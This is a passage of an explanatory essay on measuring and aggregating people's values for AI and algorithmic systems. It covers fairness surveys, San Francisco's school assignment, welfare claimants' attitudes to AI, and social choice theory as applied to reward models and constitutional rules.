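If a fairness measure can't be chosen mathematically, designers might ask people which results they consider fair. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, presented 28 versions of a medical case to 85 participants. In one version, a model trained only on patients of "Race A" detects cancer with 88 per cent accuracy, and a model trained only on patients of "Race B" does so with 78 per cent accuracy. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems: one that is 88 per cent accurate for both races, one that is 83 per cent accurate for both, and one that remains 88 per cent accurate for Race A and 78 per cent for Race B.

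When the separate models performed equally well, or participants had no information about them, participants preferred equal accuracy. When the models differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. They rated it clearly above the compromise, and less clearly above the system with 88 per cent accuracy for both races. This is odd, because the 88 per cent system would help Race B without reducing accuracy for Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that people treated the original figures as a baseline and judged changes against it. The cause of the gap also seemed to matter. If the race with the better results also had far more training data, the preference for keeping the gap was no longer statistically significant.

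These results are a poor guide to how the public would judge COMPAS. The researchers recruited through university mailing lists and data science groups, and 52 of the 85 participants rated their knowledge of machine learning above the midpoint of the scale. They also used gaps in accuracy as a proxy for gaps in base rates, because they thought base rates would confuse people. And the harm from a less accurate cancer test differs in kind from the harm of a needless night in jail. But the finding about causes is relevant to the dispute over policing. People who think a difference between groups is real may accept unequal results that they would reject if they blamed the data.

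### Two ways to measure a gap

People can also agree on what to compare and still disagree about how large the difference is. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) examines two ways to allocate scarce public services. Under ranked allocation, an agency serves everyone in the first category before it moves to the second, and everyone in the category where the money runs out has an equal chance of being served. Under weighted allocation, each category gets a fixed share of the places.

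Moon and Guha measured both absolute and relative gaps in shelter records from a large North American city, with housing for only 5 per cent of the people in its shelters. If families rank ahead of single adults, 5.5 per cent of refugee claimants get housing, compared with 4.4 per cent of other people, because refugee claimants more often live in families. An official may see a gap of about one percentage point, while someone waiting for a home may see that refugee claimants have a 26 per cent better chance, and both figures are correct. Reserving 70 per cent of places for families and 30 per cent for single adults halves the relative gap to 13 per cent.

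The relative measure is very sensitive when few people get a place. If one group's chance is 40 per cent and another's is 1 per cent, the first group is 40 times as likely to get one. If both chances rise by one percentage point, the first group is only about 20 times as likely, although the difference is still 39 points. Moon and Guha argue that ratios come closer to how people experience scarcity. This is plausible but untested, since they did not ask people in shelters. The weighted scheme gives single adults 30 per cent of the places that would have gone to families. If the families' need is greater, a smaller gap between refugees and others may not justify that loss.

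### San Francisco's school assignment

In these disputes, people disagree about which measure to use. San Francisco's school district had a method for assigning pupils to schools with well-understood mathematical guarantees, but it still did not achieve what the district wanted. Since 2011, families have been able to rank as many of the city's public elementary schools as they like. Some children have priority, including younger siblings of current pupils and children from the areas with the lowest test scores, and random numbers break ties.

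The software uses a version of a method called top trading cycles. It links each child to the first school on the family's list, and each school to the child with the highest priority there. It then looks for loops. Suppose Ana has top priority at Hill School but prefers Park School, while Ben has top priority at Park and prefers Hill. The software places Ana at Park and Ben at Hill, removes both children, and repeats the process with the remaining children and places. Economists have proved that after the basic method has run, no trade could make some children better off by their own rankings without making others worse off, and that a family cannot get a better school by lying about its preferences.

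In *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) asked why the system had nevertheless disappointed the district. They took its goals from policy documents and grouped them into four: transparency and predictability, equity and diversity, good schools, and community. They then interviewed 13 parents, read 12 online discussions and analysed the applications of 4,594 children due to start kindergarten in 2017.

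The method has precise rules, so the district could in principle explain every assignment. But the method would be transparent to families only if they could find, understand and trust the explanation. None of the interviewed parents felt they clearly understood the algorithm. Many called it "the lottery" and believed it was mostly random, and one said it could be "bingo in the background". Another said some parents recommended listing as many schools as possible, while others recommended listing only two. Since honest ranking is the best strategy, listing only two could only hurt a family that would have accepted a third school.

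Robertson and colleagues suspect that better-off families tried harder to game the system. Families with priority for low-scoring areas listed 5.5 schools on average, while other families listed 11.6. I think this is weak evidence, because a family that is unlikely to get its first choice should submit a long list even if it ranks schools honestly.

The equity results show most clearly how the formal goal differed from the district's. Of the children given priority because they lived in low-scoring areas, 96 per cent got their first choice, against 58 per cent of other children. If the aim is to satisfy preferences, these children did very well. But they enrolled in schools where on average 45.0 per cent of third graders met the state's standard in English, against 57.2 per cent at other children's schools. The priority still closed about half the gap, since the figure for their neighbourhood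 schools was 31.6 per cent.

Getting its first choice may not help a family much if it has no good options it can use. One parent with no car objected when a district counsellor suggested a school three blocks uphill for a child with special needs. Lack of time and language barriers kept some families from comparing schools at all. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council also warned that Black pupils face racism in diverse classrooms, so some parents may have had good reasons to avoid schools with higher scores. Robertson and colleagues cite Hitzig's argument that matching methods treat giving every family its first choice as the ideal outcome, which is only one idea of how to distribute schooling justly.

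The district also expected competition for pupils to improve weak schools. Parents relied heavily on reputation and on test scores that partly reflect pupils' backgrounds, and schools ended up with between 100 and nearly 700 pupils each. Parents who wanted a local school complained too. Popular schools had too few seats for the children living nearby, and pupils from some neighbourhoods were spread across all 72 elementary programmes.

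By 2018 the school board had concluded that segregation had increased since the system began. Robertson and colleagues could not compare this with what would have happened under another system, so they have not shown that the algorithm caused it. But families' preferences were already divided by race and income, and an algorithm that satisfies such preferences tends to reproduce the division. The interviews also leave out many of the people the priority was meant for. Of the 12 parents who gave their details, none was Black, and every household had at least one parent with a degree.

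### The district's replacement

The district still uses citywide choice, eight years after the board ordered a replacement. SFUSD's *Timeline of New Student Assignment Policy* lists 12 community workshops and simulations by Stanford researchers before the board adopted a plan in December 2020. The plan would have limited choice to zones, but the district never put it into effect. In SFUSD's *April 2025 Update*, officials attributed the latest delay to "district circumstances".

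On 13 October 2026 the board voted for a different system, which would guarantee every child a seat at a school near home. Families could still apply to citywide options such as language programmes. According to SFUSD (2026), the board will hold its final vote on 13 April 2027, and the system will start with children who enrol for 2028–29. The district wants the change because "where your child goes to school should not come down to luck".

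Maxwell (2026), in *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*, reports that the board voted 5–2 for the plan after nearly 3,000 people answered a district survey. Only 48 per cent said the plan would meet their needs, compared with 72 per cent for a rival plan that also let families apply to other schools with spare seats. Parents objected that the narrower choice would hurt poorer families and the city's south-east. Board members replied that open choice favours families with time to navigate the system, and that it helps some children leave their schools without fixing the problems there. Respondents judged the plans by their own families' needs, so the survey could not show whether the board was right about the effect on everyone else.

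Research for the district had already found that no policy was best on every count. *School choice in San Francisco* (Roth, 2026) reproduces the summary of a study by Lo and colleagues, who have worked with the district since 2019. They simulated several policies using past applications. Zones with reserved places made schools less segregated and kept children fairly close to home, but reduced choice. Citywide choice with reserved places and priority by distance could reduce segregation further, but made assignments harder to predict.

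The new plan prioritizes predictability and closeness to home. Because the city's neighbourhoods are segregated, the plan's effect on school segregation will depend partly on boundaries the district has yet to draw. In 2017, about three-quarters of the children who received priority because they lived in low-scoring areas enrolled in schools outside those areas. The district promises to invest first in the neighbourhoods it has served worst. If that money does not improve the local schools, children like these will have fewer ways to go elsewhere.

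## How far designers, the public and affected people differ

San Francisco's school district asked families what they thought of its enrolment plans, but many designers never ask the people a system will affect. They rely instead on polls of the general public or on their own idea of what the affected people want. Researchers have tested how well these substitutes work by asking different groups the same questions.

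### Benefit claimants and everyone else

Governments promote AI in benefits offices mainly as a way to decide claims faster, but the software may refuse more people who are entitled to the money. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain how much faster decisions would have to be to make up for such mistakes.

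The first of their three surveys, in February 2022, had 987 American participants who matched the population in age, sex and ethnicity. About a fifth were claiming benefits. Participants read that officials take eight weeks to decide a claim. They then considered 36 imaginary AI programs, each between one and six weeks faster than officials but with 5 to 30 per cent more wrongful refusals. For each program they marked a scale from 0 (definitely an official) to 100 (definitely the AI program). In September 2022 the researchers put 20 similar choices to 1,462 people in Britain, about half of whom received Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. The British participants read that officials take four weeks.

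On average, Americans accepted a rise of 2.4 percentage points in wrongful refusals for each week saved, and Britons accepted a rise of 5 points. A week is an eighth of the American wait and a quarter of the British one, so in both countries people accepted a rise of about 0.2 points for each 1 per cent cut in the wait.

Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to use the AI program in all 56 choices. The difference averaged 5.9 points on the scale in the United States and 5.7 in Britain. These differences are small compared with the variation among individuals. When the program was exactly as fast and accurate as officials, British answers averaged 45.4, slightly in favour of officials, with a standard deviation of 28.7. If answers always varied that much and followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen non-claimant would be more willing than a randomly chosen claimant about 56 times in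 100.

The researchers asked other members of each group to answer as if they belonged to the opposite group. The table compares their errors with the real difference between the groups.

| Points on the 100-point scale | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the groups' own answers | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Non-claimants' guesses about claimants | 6.4 too high | 4.2 too high |
| Claimants' guesses about non-claimants | 4.8 too low | 0.9 too low |

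American non-claimants guessed claimants' views no better than if they had assumed that claimants agreed with them, and American claimants did only a little better than if they had made the same assumption about non-claimants. In Britain, the researchers paid three pence for each guess within five points of the other group's average, on top of a £1.60 fee. British non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness, while the claimants' error was too small to distinguish from zero. Non-claimants guessed no better if they had claimed other benefits in the past, knew claimants or expected to claim soon, so an official with a relative on benefits should be wary of speaking for claimants.

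The evidence that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them comes mainly from the British survey. For that survey, the researchers had registered in advance a prediction that non-claimants would guess claimants' views badly. An earlier version of the paper, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024), described the first American survey as exploratory because the researchers had registered no predictions for it.

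A third survey, in December 2024, helps to explain the claimants' reluctance. It asked 800 Americans, half of them claimants, to choose between two AI programs in each of 30 pairs, with no option to have an official decide. Participants cared much more about wrongful refusals than about speed. Each 1 per cent increase in wrongful refusals lowered the probability that a participant would choose a program by 1.1 percentage points, while each 1 per cent cut in the wait raised it by only 0.2. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, and gave wrongful refusals 9 per cent less weight, so a greater fear of mistakes does not seem to explain their reluctance. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise. These might include the chance to explain an unusual situation to a person, though the survey did not test this.

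In this survey, claimants guessed the other group's priorities more accurately than non-claimants did on speed, but less accurately on wrongful refusals. Claimants judged the importance of speed to non-claimants about right, whereas non-claimants overestimated its importance to claimants by 8.2 points. Claimants underestimated how much non-claimants cared about wrongful refusals by 8.0 points, while non-claimants misjudged how much claimants cared by 4.9 points.

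Some of the British participants also read that a claimant could appeal to an official. They believed this, but it did not change their willingness to use the AI program by a statistically significant amount. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a press release about the study, mentions a slight increase in trust. Reading about appeals is a weak test of their value, since participants could not find out whether an appeal would work.

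The British survey also asked how each program would change participants' trust in the government. Both claimants' and non-claimants' trust depended more on the number of wrongful refusals than on the time saved. A government that speeds up decisions but wrongly refuses more claims may therefore lose trust even among non-claimants.

### What AI practitioners put first

People who build AI also differ from the public, though not always in the ways their critics expect. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022), Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues surveyed three groups of Americans: a sample of the public that matched the census, AI practitioners, and crowdworkers, who do small online tasks such as labelling data. After inattentive respondents were removed, 516 members of the public, 140 practitioners and 607 crowdworkers remained. Respondents picked the five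 most important of 12 values for AI systems. They then rated values, and chose between conflicting ones, for software that diagnoses patients, assesses loan applications, targets advertisements or recommends films.

Among the public, 76 per cent put safety in their top five, and over 60 per cent chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners were less likely than the public to choose safety and performance, and more likely to choose fairness, dignity and inclusiveness. They also rated most of the values as less important than the public did. The crowdworkers' priorities were close to the public's.

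The three groups agreed on several trade-offs. Most people in each put privacy ahead of performance and safety ahead of autonomy. They disagreed most about whether developers should accept less accurate predictions in order to treat people equally, and the public was split almost evenly. Across the three groups, respondents favoured performance in software for medical diagnosis and film recommendations, but fairness in software for loans and advertisements.

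About 52 per cent of the practitioners leaned liberal, compared with 26 per cent of the public, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this accounts for 27 per cent of the difference in the two groups' interest in fairness. People who reported experiences of discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness ahead of performance. Women and Black respondents rated most values as more important than other people did, but the small number of them among the practitioners accounts for only about 15 per cent of the practitioners' lower ratings. On these figures, hiring more women and Black engineers would close only a small part of that gap.

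The practitioners may not have been typical. The researchers recruited 156 of the original 175 through an open call on Twitter, which probably attracted people who already cared about ethics. The survey also gave everyone the same short definition of each value. It described a fair system as one that treats all people equally, which hid disagreements about what equal treatment requires. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), an interview study of practitioners, points out that the survey could show little about why people ranked the values as they did.

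### Experts and the public since then

The gap is wider on a question that affects practitioners' own work. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI and 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe. They asked whether companies should be able to train AI on public data, including copyrighted material, without the owners' explicit consent. Among practitioners, 31 per cent were in favour and 64 per cent against, compared with 4 per cent in favour and 90 per cent against among the public.

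Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners see asking for permission as a burden, and that many have well-paid jobs that depend on fast progress. Members of the public may see companies profiting from unpaid work while their own jobs are at risk. The practitioners' position is a reasonable response to competition from countries with looser copyright laws, but an engineer who decides the question alone has a personal interest in the answer. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers recruited through university mailing lists, industry contacts, Reddit and a website where people fill in one another's surveys, and people with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to respond.

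Pew Research Center (2025) made a much larger comparison, though its questions were more general. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024, according to eWeek. Of the experts, 47 per cent were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11 per cent of the public. Fifteen per cent of experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51 per cent of the public. Rossi (2026) reports in *When experts and the public see AI differently* that the gap in optimism reached about 30 percentage points for jobs but was smaller for criminal justice.

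These figures measure how people feel about AI in general, so they are a poor guide to any particular value choice. A person can be excited about AI and still oppose its use in a benefits office. Experts and the public also agreed on some practical matters, with similar shares of both wanting more control and regulation, according to Benton Institute's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites another study in which American voters considered society-wide risks from AI more likely and more serious than experts did, but both groups favoured regulation.

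The experts' answers are now two years old, and AI has changed a great deal since. The public has not become more enthusiastic. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37 per cent in 2021, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned.

### Values in research on homelessness

Experts' publications show what they spend their time on, which may differ from what they say they value in surveys. In *Who is the Right Homeless Client?*, Dilruba Showkat and colleagues (2023) examined 40 papers that applied machine learning or other statistical methods to homelessness. Much of this work predicts who will need help, who will return to a shelter, or which person should get scarce housing. Showkat and colleagues searched the papers for 67 values that an earlier study had found in machine-learning research.

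The most common values in the 40 papers were novelty, performance and openness about a study's limitations. In 36 of them, researchers judged their models by accuracy or similar measures. When authors discussed limitations, they mostly described technical ones, such as a small dataset, and wrote little about how the work might affect homeless people. Some research teams had received records that still identified people and included their medical histories. Showkat and colleagues conclude that these priorities made homeless people less visible as researchers turned them into predictors and categories.

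The count partly reflects how academic publishing works. A researcher who cares about privacy still has to report accuracy and offer something new to get a paper accepted. But a housing agency that adopts a model from such a paper will know much more about its accuracy than about its effect on the people it ranks. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025) notes similar concerns from other researchers, who question whether these tools are valid and criticise their use of administrative data that are easy to count but lack context.

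Staff in homelessness services differ in the values they hold, so no single set could replace the researchers'. Slota, Smarda and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Human Values in Homelessness Services*, surveyed 207 representatives of programmes funded by the US housing department about the values they hold in their work and those they want from AI. The answers about work formed four distinct clusters. Neither this survey nor the study of papers by Showkat's team measured what homeless people themselves want from a system that ranks them for housing.

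### Disagreement within a group

A comparison of averages can make a group seem more united than it is. Dong and colleagues had expected to find distinct types of participant, each with its own way of trading speed against mistakes, but no number of types fitted the answers best. Claimants were more reluctant on average, but they did not share one position that a single representative could put to an agency. An average over everyone would hide still more, because claimants made up only a fifth of the representative American sample.

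People differ even more visibly when nobody gives them a list of values to rank. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed instructions that 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries wrote, in their own words, about how an AI language model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and no other value reached 25 per cent.

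The people who asked for truthfulness wanted different things. Most just asked for facts or accuracy. Others wanted the model to rely on expert sources, or to present all sides so that they could decide for themselves. A smaller group asked for unpopular truths without "political correctness". A model that repeats the expert consensus would satisfy some of these people but seem censored to others.

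Some requests directly contradicted each other. Of the 229 people who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 57 per cent wanted it to and 33 per cent did not. Some hoped for emotional support, and others found the idea "very creepy". Of the 162 who mentioned limits on harmful content, 65 per cent wanted them and 23 per cent objected. One person described how a model with such limits refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent.

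These percentages are rough. Two people who independently sorted a sample of the answers into values agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The answers averaged 40 words, and people tend to leave out what they take for granted, so the 98 per cent who did not ask for privacy would not necessarily give it up.

### From an answer to a reaction

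Most of these surveys ask about systems that the respondents have never used, so respondents rely on the wording to understand what they are judging. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public about whether AI could have experiences, warns that answers may change with the framing and be unstable when people have thought little about a subject. In the welfare surveys, "10 per cent more" wrongful refusals could mean ten more for every hundred claims, or a tenth more than officials already make. The third survey removed the ambiguity by telling participants that the rate would rise from 30 to 33 per cent.

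The welfare surveys also limited participants' choices. None of the AI programs made fewer mistakes than officials, and participants could not ask for more officials to shorten the wait. The surveys therefore measure how people respond to faster decisions with no fewer mistakes, and a real system might offer a better or worse trade-off. Dong and colleagues note that officials also make mistakes and may discriminate, and that the results do not mean an agency should wait for perfect software.

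People's stated opinions also differ from their behaviour. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 90 per cent of the public respondents opposed training AI on people's work without consent, yet more than half used chatbots in their free time. Most large language models are trained on text that companies collected with little regard for copyright. The objection may still be sincere, because one person who stops using a chatbot doesn't change how it is trained. But companies can't tell from usage alone that people object, and they would greatly overestimate how many people avoid chatbots if they relied only on stated opinions.

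A similar mismatch appears in the crowdworkers' conversations with language models. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of them and found 12 responses that made factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user preferred the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that people can value truthfulness and still fail to reward it because they can't see the errors. Practitioners in the 2022 survey were enthusiastic about fairness, but recommender engineers told Yan and colleagues that they spent a tenth or less of their time on it. Those were different people, so the contrast is only suggestive, but deadlines and managers can easily keep practitioners from working on something they sincerely value.

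For affected groups, it is harder to test how survey answers relate to reactions to real decisions. A claimant who accepts a small rise in wrongful refusals in a survey may feel differently after being refused. Someone who dislikes the idea of AI may accept it once a payment arrives early. Testing this would mean following the same people from a survey through a real decision, which Dong and colleagues did not do.

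Jakesch and colleagues warn that even a perfect survey could not show which value should come first, because a majority can be wrong. They propose instead that guidelines require practitioners to justify any choice that goes against a widely held preference. For a benefits office, the relevant preference would be the claimants'. The office would have to explain why it accepts more wrongful refusals in exchange for speed, which claimants value only half as much as other people do.

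## What is lost when many people's values become one target

A benefits office can survey claimants and everyone else, but it still has to turn their answers into one setting for its software. The makers of language models face the same task with many more people and questions. They need an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's judgements into one. Some never consciously pick a rule, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of training a model on people's preferences amounts to such a rule.

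### How many judgements become one target

Four methods are common:

- Averaged ratings: people score each output, for instance from 1 to 10, and designers aim for the highest mean.
- Majority labels: several people judge the same item, and designers keep the most common answer.
- A reward model: people see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Designers use these choices to fit a second model, which gives any reply a score called a reward, and then train the language model to write replies that score highly. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.
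- A written rule set: designers write down principles, and a model judges replies by them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls its version constitutional AI.

A written rule set still involves aggregation. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that in the original version of constitutional AI, a model compares pairs of replies using the principles, and its choices train a reward model. Someone also has to decide which principles go on the list. Anthropic's researchers admitted that they had compiled their first list "in a fairly ad-hoc way".

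Each method of combining people's judgments loses information. Averaging ratings preserves how strongly people feel only if one person's 8 means the same as another's. Majority labels make a vote of 51 to 49 look like a unanimous one. A choice between two replies does not show how much better the chosen reply was, or whether the person was thinking of their own taste or the public good. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often distinguish between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request, which a single choice cannot record.

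### A majority without the people affected

Suppose a city asks 1,000 residents whether it should use software to select benefit claims for investigation. Of these residents, 200 claim benefits, about the same share as in the American welfare survey. If 70 per cent of the 800 non-claimants (560 people) and 40 per cent of the claimants (80 people) accept the software, the city can truthfully announce 64 per cent support (640 people), although 120 of the 200 people whose claims the software would score do not accept it.

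A larger or more representative sample would not help, because this one already matches the population. If every claimant refused, 56 per cent of residents would still accept. Giving claimants' answers extra weight would reverse the result only if they made up more than two-thirds of the total weight. The city would learn more by reporting the two groups separately.

The claimants' majority does not settle the matter alone, because other residents pay for the benefits and have a legitimate interest in preventing fraud. But if the software works badly, a non-claimant risks very little, while a claimant could be left unable to pay rent. Counting acceptances gives their answers equal weight. The same problem can arise when people rate a language model's replies. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that pooling raters' preferences can favour the majority among them. Many of these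 raters have been crowdworkers, so some groups affected by a reply may have no members among them.

### When a third option changes the winner

With more than two options, the result can depend on the rule for combining opinions, even if no one's opinion changes. Suppose 100 people rank three replies to a medical question. Reply A answers in full, Reply B answers briefly and recommends seeing a doctor, and Reply C has the same content as B in clumsier words. A Borda count gives each reply two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third.

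| Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 people: A, B, C | 110 | 55 | 0 |
| 45 people: B, C, A | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Total | 110 | 145 | 45 |

In a straight vote between A and B, A wins by 55 to 45. Under the Borda count, B wins by 145 to 110. If the designers delete C, a first-place ranking is worth only one point and A wins again, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

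The Borda result has some merit, since B looks like a compromise. Nobody ranks B last, while 45 people rank A last. But C is only a poor copy of B, so C's place in the rankings shows little about how much those 45 people dislike A. They might find A dangerous or just slightly too long.

Under this rule, voters can also gain by lying about their preferences. If A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, the totals become 110 for A, 100 for C and 90 for B, and A wins. Borda is said to have answered this complaint by insisting that his scheme was meant for honest people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014, revised December 2025).

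### What Arrow's theorem does and does not imply

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no rule for combining rankings escapes every difficulty of this kind. His theorem applies when a finite group of people rank three or more options. It asks for a rule that meets five conditions:

1. The rule works for any rankings that people might submit.
2. It produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
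3. If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
4. No single person's preferences always prevail.
5. The group's order of X and Y depends only on how people order X and Y.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all five. The Borda count breaks the last condition, because the presence of C changed the order of A and B. Majority voting between pairs breaks the second condition. If three people rank the options A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

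Designers therefore have to give up at least one condition, and their choice can determine the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues describe 23 voters whose rankings produce a different winner under each of three rules. C wins under a Borda count, A wins under instant run-off (which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes), and B wins under a method that drops the narrowest majority in a cycle. A company that reports what "people prefer" without naming its rule has only partly explained its result.

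Groups can still make consistent choices in some cases, so Arrow's theorem does not show that the will of the people is an illusion, as some political theorists claim. The theorem applies only when there are three or more options, and it does not rule out majority voting when people's preferences follow a common scale. If everyone has a favourite temperature for porridge and likes it less the further it is from that temperature, majority voting among an odd number of people never produces a cycle, and the middle voter's favourite wins. People can also grade each option separately, for example as "good" or "poor", and the group can rank the options by their median grade. With an odd number of people, this method meets all five conditions once they are restated for grades.

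These ways around Arrow's theorem would not help the claimants in the city's survey. A majority vote between accepting and rejecting the software raises none of Arrow's problems, but it would reflect the preferences of the 800 non-claimants, and a median grade probably would too. Arrow's conditions require consistency and exclude a dictator, but they do not protect a minority that bears most of the burden.

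### Why a reward model can act like a Borda count

Designers usually fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula:

chance that people pick B over A = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of B − reward of A))

A formula converts the difference between two replies' rewards into the chance that a person will choose one over the other. If the rewards are equal, each reply has an even chance, and if one leads by a point, it has a 73 per cent chance. The designers adjust the rewards until the formula matches people's choices as closely as possible. The model receives the prompt and the replies but not the identity of the person choosing, so it treats disagreement between people as random error around one shared opinion.

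*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the resulting rewards put replies in the same order as a Borda count, which ranks them by average win rate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to earlier work on ranking and gives a short proof. At the best fit, each reply's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards must follow the order of the actual win rates.

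In the medical example, only 45 per cent of people prefer B to A, but if people compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting reward model will predict that about 63 per cent do. B's score is raised by its wins over C, its clumsy copy, which it beats in every comparison. B therefore wins an average of 72.5 per cent of its comparisons, while A wins 55 per cent against each rival. These averages are the Borda totals of 145 and 110 divided by two. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a smaller case in which three people out of five like blue best, but red wins because nobody ranks it last.

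The result changes if designers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, a step Halpern and colleagues report is common in prominent systems. A then beats both other replies and gets the highest reward. The step therefore determines which reply the language model learns to give, though to an engineer it may look like removing noise from the data.

A Borda count also gives too little weight to strong feelings. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose the information wastes a minute for each of 80 students and saves an hour of searching for each of the other 20. Including it wastes 80 minutes in total and saves 20 hours, but four-fifths of the comparisons will favor leaving it out. The researchers also proved that no method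 that uses only comparisons can always identify the option with the highest average benefit. They do not conclude that designers should always follow the strongest feelings, since catering to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Later results on reward models

The proof that links reward models to Borda counts assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every reply. Real reward models have limited data and score all replies with one shared set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues survey research on the problems these differences cause. When a simple reward model scores each reply by a weighted sum of its features, the best overall fit can rank one reply above another that every rater prefers. The weights have to suit all the comparisons at once, and a pair on which the raters are unanimous may have little influence on them. This result does not show how often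 the failure happens.

Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and these near-copies cause problems. Researchers have proposed giving less weight to replies that resemble many others, but designers then have to decide what counts as similar.

Cycles may also become more likely with more raters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, for preferences in general, the chance of a majority cycle approaches certainty as the pool of raters grows. Real people share many opinions, so the proof does not show how often cycles occur in practice. One proposed response is a maximal lottery, which picks a reply at random, using probabilities that no other lottery can beat on average. In the three-person cycle, each option would get a one-third chance. But when one option beats all the others, the lottery always picks it, so the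 45 people who prefer B would never get B.

Training can then exaggerate whatever the reward model has learned. Suppose a language model starts out giving replies A and B equally often, and the reward model gives B the small lead that corresponds to a 63 per cent preference. Under the standard formula, mild training makes B about 1.7 times as frequent as A, and training that pushes five times as hard towards high rewards makes B about 14 times as frequent. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, found signs of such narrowing when they put survey questions to language models before and after alignment training. In nearly all the models, the answers moved further from the spread of human answers. For Google's Gemma, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 means an identical spread. The models tested are now more than two years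 old.

Designers can recover some of the lost information with fairly little extra data. If each person makes only one comparison, designers can't distinguish a population of people who hardly care from one that is evenly split between passionate opponents. Under certain assumptions, they can tell the two apart if each person makes two comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model estimate a range of scores for each reply. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Without knowing which raters had done which task, their models detected far more unexplained disagreement in the combined data than in either part. The team then scored each reply by the low end of its range and tried prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. This reward model preferred the harmful answer in 13 per cent of cases,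 compared with 25 per cent for an ordinary one trained on the same data. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was slightly lower, at 66 per cent rather than 68. Using the low end gives more influence to whoever objects most, which is sensible for dangerous requests but could make a model too cautious about controversial ones.

### Fair principles instead of true ones

Improving the arithmetic used to combine people's values does not settle what would entitle anyone to build those values into a system that others must live with. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that designers should not try to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. Every major theory, at least in Western philosophy, either has implications that seem clearly wrong or leaves too much undecided. Even someone who found the true theory could not convince everyone else by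 evidence and argument, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live. Building that theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel therefore asks which principles people could accept as fair while they continue to disagree about morality.

He considers three ways to find such principles. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people endorse for different reasons, as religious and secular people may both support human rights. Another is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. The last is to combine people's views through voting and public discussion.

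The city's 64 per cent figure does not show how often the software makes mistakes or how serious they are. Someone behind a veil of ignorance, who did not know whether they would be a claimant, would want to know both. They might reject the software despite the majority's support, or accept it if the alternative were worse.

One weakness of Gabriel's proposal, which he acknowledges, is that people can agree on the wording of principles without agreeing on what they mean. A review of 84 sets of AI principles found that they converged on values such as fairness and privacy but differed over what these meant and how to apply them. Another weakness is that the proposal assumes people are free and equal. This is itself a moral belief, and someone who thinks one group should rule another will not find the procedure fair. Still, the belief is much less demanding than a complete moral theory, and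 people who want protection from other people's values have good reason to accept it.

### Public input into the rules of language models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public about the rules for their models. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules and vote on one another's proposals. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic built a constitution from statements that had support across opinion groups. About half of the ideas in this public version matched the company's own constitution, and it put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility.

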